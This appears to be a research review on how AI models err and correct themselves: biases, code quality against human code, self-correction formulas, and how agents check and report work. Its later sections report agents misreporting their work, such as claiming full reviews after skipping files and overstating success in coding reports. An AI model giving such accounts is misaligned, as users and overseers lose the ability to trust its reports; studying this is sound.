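| Escalation of commitment | stick with a failing project they have invested in | −0.070 |
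| Availability | judge by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 |

In every model, the results for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment leaned in the opposite direction from the human bias. The effect for availability bias was close to zero and changed sign in one model.

Kraishan made 12,350 calls to the models but used only five scenarios for each bias. Repeating a scenario hundreds of times shows precisely how the models respond to it, but gives very little information about how they would respond to a different one. When each scenario counts as one observation, only anchoring and the reversal of framing remain statistically reliable. Loss aversion has the largest average effect, but its results varied so much between scenarios that the 95% interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031, which includes zero.

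The results also differ from those of Malberg and colleagues, who built the benchmark and reported biases in the human direction across the 20 models they tested. Kraishan used newer models and more samples per question, and can't tell which of these accounts for the difference. One suggestion is that training models to sound rational has pushed them past neutral and into the opposite bias. On the loss-aversion questions, maximising the expected payoff would produce the same reversal. There were no human participants, so the "human direction" is the one Malberg and colleagues took from earlier research.

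Models that reason before answering showed slightly more bias than comparable models that don't, by 0.031, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias also didn't reliably shrink as a model wrote more reasoning. If people's biases come from quick, intuitive judgement, as one popular theory holds, then models that think for longer should have shown less bias.

The test of longer thinking was narrower than planned, though. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 followed Kraishan's limits on reasoning length, and it used about 620 tokens on average even when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and the other two reasoning models often exceeded theirs. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and, with so few scenarios, could also be luck.

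The reversed framing effect complicates the design of checks. A reviewer who tests only whether wording sways a model in the same direction as it sways people will pass a model that is swayed just as far in the opposite direction.

### The same function, written twice

Code allows a closer comparison, because a person and a model can write the same function from the same description. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. They gave three models the programmer's description of each function and its opening line, which names the function and its inputs. For ChatGPT, they used versions that other researchers had already generated in the same way. They then checked all the versions with static analysis tools, which scan a program for suspicious patterns without running it.

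The mix of warnings clearly differed between human and AI code. In the human Python, 47% of the warnings were about accessing parts of an object that its author had marked as internal. In the models' Python, the most common warning was about inputs that a function never uses. That warning appeared about 27,000 times in the human code, 33,000 times in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's. Human Java drew warnings about tangled branching and overly general error handling, while the models' Java drew warnings about leftover debugging print statements and unused inputs.

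It is harder to say how much of this is a difference in mistakes. A warning is not necessarily a fault in the sense of this report, since programmers often use an object's internals on purpose. Some of the contrast also probably comes from what the programmers and the models could each see. The models had to accept every input named in the opening line, but they couldn't see the rest of the project, which might have explained why an input was there. They also couldn't write code that used the internals of objects they had never seen.

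Overall, neither people nor the models consistently wrote fewer functions with warnings. ChatGPT had warnings in 39% of its Python functions, people in 55% and Qwen in 62%. In Java, Qwen had the lowest share at 27%, followed by people at 34%. But all three models wrote more functions that triggered a security warning than people did, in both languages.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) extended the comparison to 787,562 functions by adding C, where programmers manage memory by hand. In C, the security pattern partly reversed. Human code had more of the serious memory-related warnings and more security warnings overall (58,061, against 36,973 to 49,907 for the models). But human C functions were also longer, averaging 26 lines against 7 to 15 for the models. The study's counts and average lengths imply about 8 security warnings per thousand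 lines for people and 10 to 25 for the models.

Which of these counts is fairer depends on whether the short functions do everything they should. Improta and colleagues suspect that they often don't, and that the missing lines would handle errors and unusual inputs. Such omissions are hard for a pattern scanner to find because there is no line to flag.

Both studies tested old models. ChatGPT here means the April 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Improta and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found quality warnings in about two thirds of its answers and security warnings in about one third. They drew the tasks from a set chosen for its tendency to cause trouble, so the model's usual rates may differ.

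### What happens to code after people accept it

Another way to compare the two is to track which code people later have to undo or repair. A contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five coding agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the rest. For merged changes, the study looked for signs that someone had reverted (undone) the change within 90 days.

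| Author | Share merged | Typical size (lines changed) | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed reliably from people, and they differed in opposite directions, so an average for all AI code would hide most of what the table shows. Security warnings also differed from the laboratory results, appearing in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its changes were several times larger than those of people or the other agents, so they contained more code that could trigger a warning.

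The revert figures are rough. Kraishan searched the later changes to the most heavily edited file for messages that described a revert. This search misses rewrites whose messages don't mention a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

Two further studies traced bugs back to their origin. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked for changes whose messages contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then used an algorithm to find the earlier change that introduced each bug. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all in Python projects, and divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. In all four quarters, the agents' changes were less often the source of a bug than people's changes were. The difference was statistically significant only in the last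 quarter, and even then it was tiny.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) used an archive of over 180 million code repositories. They found that changes by AI preceded a human bug fix 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as their share would predict, and that people reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often.

### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

In these field studies, agents look about as reliable as people or somewhat better, but the laboratory studies found more security problems in the models' code. Part of the gap exists because a 2025 agent can read the project, run its tests and try again, whereas a 2023 chatbot wrote a function in one go.

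The two kinds of study also count different things. A scanner flags a pattern whether or not it ever causes trouble, while a revert or bug fix happens only after somebody notices a problem. Field studies of merged code also leave out the pull requests that maintainers rejected or left unmerged, which were 46% of Devin's and 57% of Copilot's. The revert rates therefore cover only faults that got past a human check, and they don't show how often agents introduce faults.

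The choice of task can distort the comparison even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents introduce a fault in 5% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while people do so in 4% and 15%. The agents are worse at both. But if nine tenths of the agents' work is easy and only four tenths of the people's, then

agents: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

people: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 15% = 10.6%

and the agents look much safer. This is close to what happens in practice. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-defined work such as documentation, tests and updates to the outside software a project relies on. They matched the number of human and agent pull requests within each quarter, but not the type of task. In the revert study, only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests even came from the same projects as the human ones.

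The tasks that agents appear to do depend on how researchers detect the agents. Khosravani and Mockus report that agents detected through pull requests appear to work mostly on new features, while those detected through signatures in individual changes appear to do maintenance. A census of pull requests missed 79% of the projects in which they had detected Claude Code through its changes. The revert study and the study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues start from the same pull-request dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate samples.

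Improta and colleagues paired each human function with a model's version, which removes the problem of task choice, but their models had no project to look at and nobody to review the result. A fairer test would assign real tasks at random to people and agents, give both the same access to the project, and record the faults before and after review. It would also have to record which tasks each got wrong, because two authors with the same fault rate can catch more of each other's mistakes if they fail on different tasks.

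## How a model notices and corrects an error in its own answer

In the simplest form of self-review, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model is given the question and its own answer again, with an instruction to check the answer. It does this without running code, looking anything up or getting help from another reviewer.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into noticing that something is wrong, finding where, and fixing it. Li gave three models 500 school maths problems each, then tested them on the ones they got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%. A model can evidently fix an error without noticing it, probably because an instruction to check makes it redo the problem, and the second attempt is sometimes right.

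To test the middle part, Li asked each model where its error was and gave the answer back as a hint. GPT-3.5 then fixed only 15% of its errors and Haiku 13%. Li writes that hints hurt all the models, but the third, DeepSeek, went from 5 fixes out of 30 to 8. The hints may have pointed to the wrong step. In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that models could correct an error once they had its true location (cited in Chen, Qu and Wang, *The Calibration Floor*, 2026).

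### When a review raises accuracy

A review can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at first, and its review makes 5% of the right answers wrong and corrects 15% of the wrong ones, it loses 4 right answers and gains 3. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, even though the review corrects wrong answers at three times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

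The review breaks even when it fixes as many answers as it spoils, so that (1 − a)f = ah, or

f/h = a/(1 − a)

To avoid lowering accuracy, a review must fix a large enough share of the wrong answers relative to the share of right answers it spoils. The required ratio is 1 for a model that is right half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at 95%, a review that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. A more accurate model needs a better review because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

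In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived an equivalent formula and measured both rates for 11 models. On GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%. It fixed 24% of its errors and changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. That ratio of about 7.5 was below the nearly 15 it needed to break even, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. Qwen2.5-72B fixed 7.5% of its errors but changed just 0.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose slightly, from 95.7% to 95.9%.

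If a model changes only the answers it has marked as wrong, f is the share of wrong answers it marks (the detection rate) times the share of those it corrects (the repair rate). A model that detects 40% of its errors and repairs half of those has an f of 0.2. Similarly, h is the share of right answers it marks as wrong times the share of those it then gets wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one other answer, so changing a wrong answer always fixes it and changing a right one always makes it wrong.

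### Why the early successes did not hold up

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues suggested that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. In 2023, papers on several methods, including Self-Refine, RCI and Reflexion, reported gains from having a model criticise and revise its own work. But when Huang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich calculates that, because only nine answers were wrong to begin with, the review fixed at most nine and spoiled between eight and 17 right ones.

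A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, explains why the earlier results had looked better. RCI used the correct answers to decide which responses to revise and left the right ones alone, so h was zero by design. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same help, its score rose from 191 to 195. Reflexion also used the correct answers, which a user who needs a review wouldn't have, to write its feedback.

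Other studies made the first answer worse than it had to be. In some tasks, Self-Refine's instructions for the first answer included examples with the wrong labels, while its instructions for the revision were sound. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the better instructions.

Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. They traced the difficulty to feedback, since models could revise well when given reliable criticism but could seldom produce it themselves. Self-correction did work on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model can easily check whether its sentence contains five required words. If it has listed politicians born in New York, it can check each person's birthplace separately.

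### Newer tests of the same idea

Newer models still correct themselves much better when their answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task was a logic puzzle in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. All five models improved after reviewing their answers. Mistral Large, the weakest, went from 35% to 65% correct, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

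On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, the same Mistral model fixed about 10% of its errors and spoiled about 63% of its right answers. Its accuracy nevertheless rose, from 9.5% to 12.5%, because it had so few right answers to spoil. (With so few questions right, a jump of that size could also be luck, and Stav and colleagues do not count it as significant.)

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested a larger set of 29 open models on three tasks. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. On GSM8K, review raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 17% to 43%, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71% for the older Llama 3 of the same size before any review. Something in Zhang's set-up probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers,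 the same problem Kamoi and colleagues found in the 2023 work.

Chen and colleagues describe how scoring software can make a model appear to have corrected a mistake when it hasn't. The software has to pick the final answer out of the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the model runs out of room before stating an answer. If the second response then states the right answer, the score goes up. The score can also go down if the first response is right but the review rambles and never gets to an answer.

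To separate the effect of readability from that of changed answers, Chen and colleagues looked at cases where both responses contained a readable answer. In the 12 tests where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected the score more than changes of answer did. When they forced a readable answer out of the reasoning the models had already written, the apparent effect of review moved a median of 71% of the way towards the effect measured on readable answers alone. Models with 4 to 12 billion weights hardly ever changed their answers, for better or worse. The smallest models did change theirs, often for the worse. In five tests of two much larger models, the whole effect came from readability, though those samples were small.

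Rewording the instruction doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on Llama 3 8B. When they asked the question again, the model fixed 29% of its errors and spoiled 9% of its right answers, averaged over three tasks. Telling it to look for mistakes raised these figures to 49% and 32%, and stressing confidence lowered them to 15% and 4%. The wording made the model more or less likely to change its answers, but no better at telling which ones to change. Zhang compared five wordings across 11 models on the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones spoiled more answers than they fixed.

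### Training a model to correct itself

If instructions that lead a model to fix more wrong answers also lead it to change more right ones to wrong, training might improve both results. The obvious method is to train the model to imitate examples of successful corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Before this training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, and it changed about 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

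Training on wrong answers followed by right ones made the model worse at correcting itself. Its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.2% when it reviewed its answers, presumably because every example had taught it that the first answer was wrong. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same prevented this drop, but review then raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. With another set of examples, the model learnt never to change its answers.

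Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the model makes different ones once training has changed it. Second, the easiest way to do well in training is to give the best possible first answer and then leave it unchanged.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning on answers the model writes during training. The first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. After this training, reviewing its first answer raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 points. It corrected wrong answers on 5.8% of all problems, up from 4.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from making fewer right answers wrong, which happened on 1.4% of problems, down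 from 15.8%.

SCoRe needs an answer key during training, to score the model's attempts, but not when the model is in use. It therefore suits maths and programming better than tasks such as summarising contracts.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model has to look for an error before it can fix it, and often it doesn't look. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests this by planting errors. In one version of a test, the user asks for 1 + 1 and states that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user, but it stops without correcting the same statement in its own reply.

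Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is how much less often it corrects errors in its own replies than the same errors in users' messages. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% in its own replies has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28/0.80). The average was 64.5% across 14 open models, none of them trained to reason at length. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted errors, and 448 problems with mistakes that models had actually made.

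Tsui planted the errors, including many the model would never have made, so the result doesn't show that models miss 64.5% of their own errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least that many, but it's unclear whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or didn't use it.

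Besides who made the error, the two versions differ in where the model starts writing. A model answering a user starts a new reply, whereas a model continuing its own text has just finished a sentence that already answers the question, so it would naturally stop there. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate this explanation from the one based on who made the error.

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The added word keeps the reply from ending, and Tsui suggests that models have learnt from their training text that such words tend to introduce second thoughts. The three test sets contain only problems with errors in them, so the result doesn't show how many right answers would become wrong if "Wait" were added to them.

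Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. People usually remove false starts before they publish, so a model trained on their writing sees few examples of someone catching a mistake halfway through.

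Two results support this explanation. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot.

Tsui also found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently depending on whether an error was in a user's message or in their own reply. Shifting the activity towards the "user" state made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies, while a random shift of the same size generally did not. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

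Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance that passes from one step of writing to the next, and use a number ρ for whether such disturbances die out (ρ below 1) or persist and grow (ρ of 1 or more). In their theory, a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word like "Wait" overcomes it if the word's effect κ, which lies between 0 and 1, satisfies

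κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

But when ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative. At ρ = 1.5 it is −0.2, so any word that has any effect should remove the blind spot, and the formula can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". The theory also assumes that a model's own error is an internal disturbance while a user's error arrives as text, but in Tsui's experiment both arrive as text. Petrova and Vejsiu report that the theory closely matches measured blind spots, but that doesn't fix these problems, and Tsui's explanation has much better support.

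### Signs of doubt inside the model

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that a model can find fault with an answer it has just chosen by using a second signal, partly independent of the probabilities behind that choice. In their account, this signal appears once the answer is complete and the model can process the question and answer together. If a model always writes its most probable answer, the original probabilities alone can't show that another answer was better.

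Researchers tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. Then it saw its answer again, judged whether it was right, and gave a second answer. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. They trained a simple classifier to predict the model's verdict from this activity.

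Among wrong answers, the probability the model had given its answer did not predict whether it would notice the error, scoring 0.48 when guessing would score 0.5. The model's stated confidence scored 0.74, and the classifier scored at least 0.89. So the model's verdict is largely determined before anyone asks for it, and its stated confidence omits some of the information in the signal.

To test whether the signal affects the model's judgment of its answer or only accompanies it, the researchers scrambled the answer inside the model, which destroyed its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring normal activity at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. When the researchers instead removed only the activity at the line break, the ability was unchanged, because the last word of the answer carries much the same information.

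Gemma still missed most of its errors, accepting 68% of its wrong answers along with 98% of its right ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. In each group, about a third of the changed answers were now right. These figures imply that it fixed about 15% of its errors. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, as expected if it changed almost no right answers to wrong ones.

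A signal that identified fixable errors would let a system ask for a revision only where it was likely to work. The classifier could identify them only weakly in Gemma, scoring 0.61, though none of the model's visible behaviour did better than chance. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.77. Zhang tested a form of selective revision that used information available from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. For another model, on the questions about cause and correlation, revising every answer would have raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but the selective rule prevented all of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

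### Do weaker models fix more of their errors?

Li's study reports what it calls the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek got 94% of the problems right but fixed only 17% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 (66% right) fixed 27% and Claude 3 Haiku (70% right) fixed 29%. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic mistakes.

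DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five. Three more fixes would have matched GPT-3.5's rate, so the gap could easily be chance. The gap was much clearer when the models had up to three rounds of review. DeepSeek then fixed 20% of its errors, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Haiku.

A difference in the errors left over could produce such a gap even if the models were equally good at fixing each kind. Suppose every model fixes 40% of its arithmetic slips and 10% of its other errors. Li reports that slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, so

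GPT-3.5: 0.62 × 40% + 0.38 × 10% ≈ 29%

DeepSeek: 0.22 × 40% + 0.78 × 10% ≈ 17%

which is very close to what Li found in a single round. The fit is less impressive for Haiku. Slips were 37% of its errors, which gives 21% instead of the observed 29%. The shares themselves are also shaky, because each model classified its own errors, and DeepSeek's (44%, 33% and 22%) can't come from all 30 of its errors. They would fit a sample of nine.

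The pattern is not consistent elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested small and large versions of three model families on three tasks, and the larger version fixed a greater share of its errors in six of the nine comparisons. The results of Stav and colleagues, shown in the table below, also allow a check. Each cell gives accuracy before review, then the share of errors fixed, both in per cent.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Hard reasoning, open answers | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions |
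|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 / 50 | 17 / 15 | 28 / 12 | 10 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 / 74 | 29 / 14 | 35 / 20 | 11 / 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 / 58 | 38 / 24 | 42 / 27 | 17 / 19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 / 68 | 35 / 22 | 39 / 11 | 14 / 17 |
| Gemini Pro | 97 / 100 | 81 / 9 | 84 / 25 | 34 / 16 |

Gemini Pro (version 3 on the first three tasks, 2.5 on the last) was the most accurate model on all four tasks. On the open reasoning questions, it fixed a smaller share of its errors than any other model, as the paradox would predict. But it fixed the largest share on the logic puzzles, where it made very few errors, and ranked second and third on the other two tasks.

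The fairest way to compare how well a weaker and a stronger model fix errors is to give both the same errors, as Tsui did by planting them. Tsui tested two reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by the same method, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. On the school maths problems, the larger model corrected 89% of the errors in users' messages and the smaller one 69%. The larger model also did better on the other two test sets, and on errors in its own replies. These results cover only one pair of models, but they suggest that the stronger model is better at fixing a given error, and that any paradox comes from differences in the errors each model still makes. A repair rate measured on one model may therefore overestimate its successor's rate, because the successor will no longer make many of the easy mistakes.

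## How AI agents check finished work and report on it

Most of the models described so far could only reread their answers, but an agent with a computer can run its solution and see what happens. The result also reaches the model as new input, which may help because models often overlook errors in their own text.

One task in TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, is to complete a proof that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers. The agent has to fill two gaps and get Coq, a program that checks proofs, to accept the result. In one run, the model GLM-5.2 filled both gaps and ran Coq, which rejected line 13. The model found that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote that step and ran Coq again. Coq accepted the proof, and the agent stopped.

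Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, give this run as an example of checking that works. To find out how often it works, they needed to know whether each solution was right before the agent checked it, and the benchmark scores only the final result. So they went back through the recorded runs of ten models:

1. Three language models read each record and voted on the command after which a complete solution first existed.
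2. The researchers set up a fresh copy of the task and replayed the agent's commands up to that point.
3. The benchmark's official tests scored the replayed solution.
4. The researchers compared this score with what the agent's own checks had shown.

The first step is the least certain. On 20 runs whose labels people had corrected by hand, the three models' labels were right 77% to 87% of the time.

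### The first round of checks

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although their standard instructions didn't tell them to. The checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

Average accuracy rose 25.4 points, from 31.93% for first solutions to 57.34% for final ones, and every model gained at least 14.6 points. Checking evidently helps, though the gain includes the effect of everything an agent does after its first complete solution. Some first solutions were also drafts that the agent might never have submitted, because the labelling rules counted a solution as complete even if the agent later called it preliminary.

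The 61% detection rate covers only the checks an agent makes before its first repair. Multiplying each model's rates together suggests that repairing the errors found by these checks accounts for 18 or 19 of the 25 points. Most of the rest must come from agents later fixing wrong solutions that had passed these checks.

The four models with the best final scores (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, all at 77–79%) detected only 49–58% of their wrong first solutions, while the six Qwen models detected 63–72%. This is probably because stronger models make fewer mistakes that crash a program immediately, so a larger share of their mistakes are hard to detect. But the stronger models fixed 68–76% of the errors they detected, compared with 24–55% for the Qwen models.

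### What a passed check is worth

Agents' checks found nothing wrong with 90.25% of right solutions and less than 40% of wrong ones. But most of the solutions were wrong to begin with, so those that passed were right only 51.52% of the time.

Take 100 first solutions, of which 32 are right and 68 are wrong. About 29 of the right ones pass, and so do about 26 of the wrong ones. That makes 55 passes, of which 29, or 53%, are right. (The measured figure is slightly lower because Luo and colleagues averaged the ten models' separate rates.) In general, if a is the share of solutions that are right, s the share of right solutions that pass and m the share of wrong solutions that pass, then

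chance that a passed solution is right = as / (as + (1 − a)m)

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 solutions are right and the check is the same. About 72 of the right solutions and 8 of the 20 wrong ones pass, so a solution that passes is right 90% of the time. The check also flags 12 wrong solutions and 8 right ones, so its alarms become less reliable and are correct only 60% of the time.

The 90% figure depends on the check catching the same share of a better model's errors, and the results for the four strongest models suggest that it would catch fewer. If it caught only half, 10 wrong solutions would pass and the figure would fall only to 88%, so the starting accuracy matters much more here than the exact detection rate. GPT-5.5 also detected about half of its errors, but only 49% of its first solutions were right, and 64% of the solutions that passed its own checks were correct.

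### Reports of complete reviews

The person who set the task usually sees only the agent's final report, not these commands. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark for testing whether such reports match the work.

Researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as finding the main security risks in a billing service or deciding whether 240 mathematical proofs were ready for sign-off. Each job involved between 100 and 519 files, and the agent had to write a one-page brief and describe what its review had covered. The eight commercial models could fit all of a job's files into their input at once, so they didn't need to skip any for lack of room.

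The researchers then searched each run's record for lines of text that occur in only one file. They counted a whole file as read if even one such line had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports on these incomplete reviews with the list of files read and unread. It classed 80.4% of the reports as misleading, because they either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not mention that the review was incomplete (27.5%).

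Each job also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

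Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim does harm by giving the reader no reason to look again.

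In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues tested six of the models both when they had to hand parts of the job to sub-agents and when they were forbidden to. With sub-agents, the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30%.

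These rates describe long, tedious reviews, not agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and tangled partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also mostly used Claude Opus to develop the jobs, which may have biased the results against that model.

Newer models look better in their developers' own tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's system card, the rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But on OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, so an agent that summarises its code honestly may still misreport what it read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000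 coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show whether reports in particular have become more accurate.

### Overstatement in ordinary work

Agents also make false claims in everyday programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and agents in public projects. They collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported, and sorted 339 such claims into four types. A few claims belonged to more than one type.

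| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it from the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

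Overstated success took several forms. In 110 claims, the agent declared something complete when a required part was missing, and in 71 it promised behaviour under a condition that its code didn't handle. In another 56, it treated a narrow result as proof of a broader one. For example, one agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. An agent's own checks can similarly miss a wrong solution when they cover less than the task requires.

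These proportions may not hold for false claims that nobody catches. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues compared the claims in a separate sample of 435 reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In the cases that users had challenged, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, and typically between five and six minutes of recorded agent time.

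### Not noticing and not reporting

An agent may report that a faulty program works because it hasn't detected the error, or it may have information about the error and leave it out. The report is false either way, but the two problems need different remedies.

Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without flagging the change, then certified the proof. This looks like a failure to notice the error. The skipped files look more like a failure to report, because the record of which files the agent opened was part of its own input. Even so, an agent might lose track of which files it had opened over a long run.

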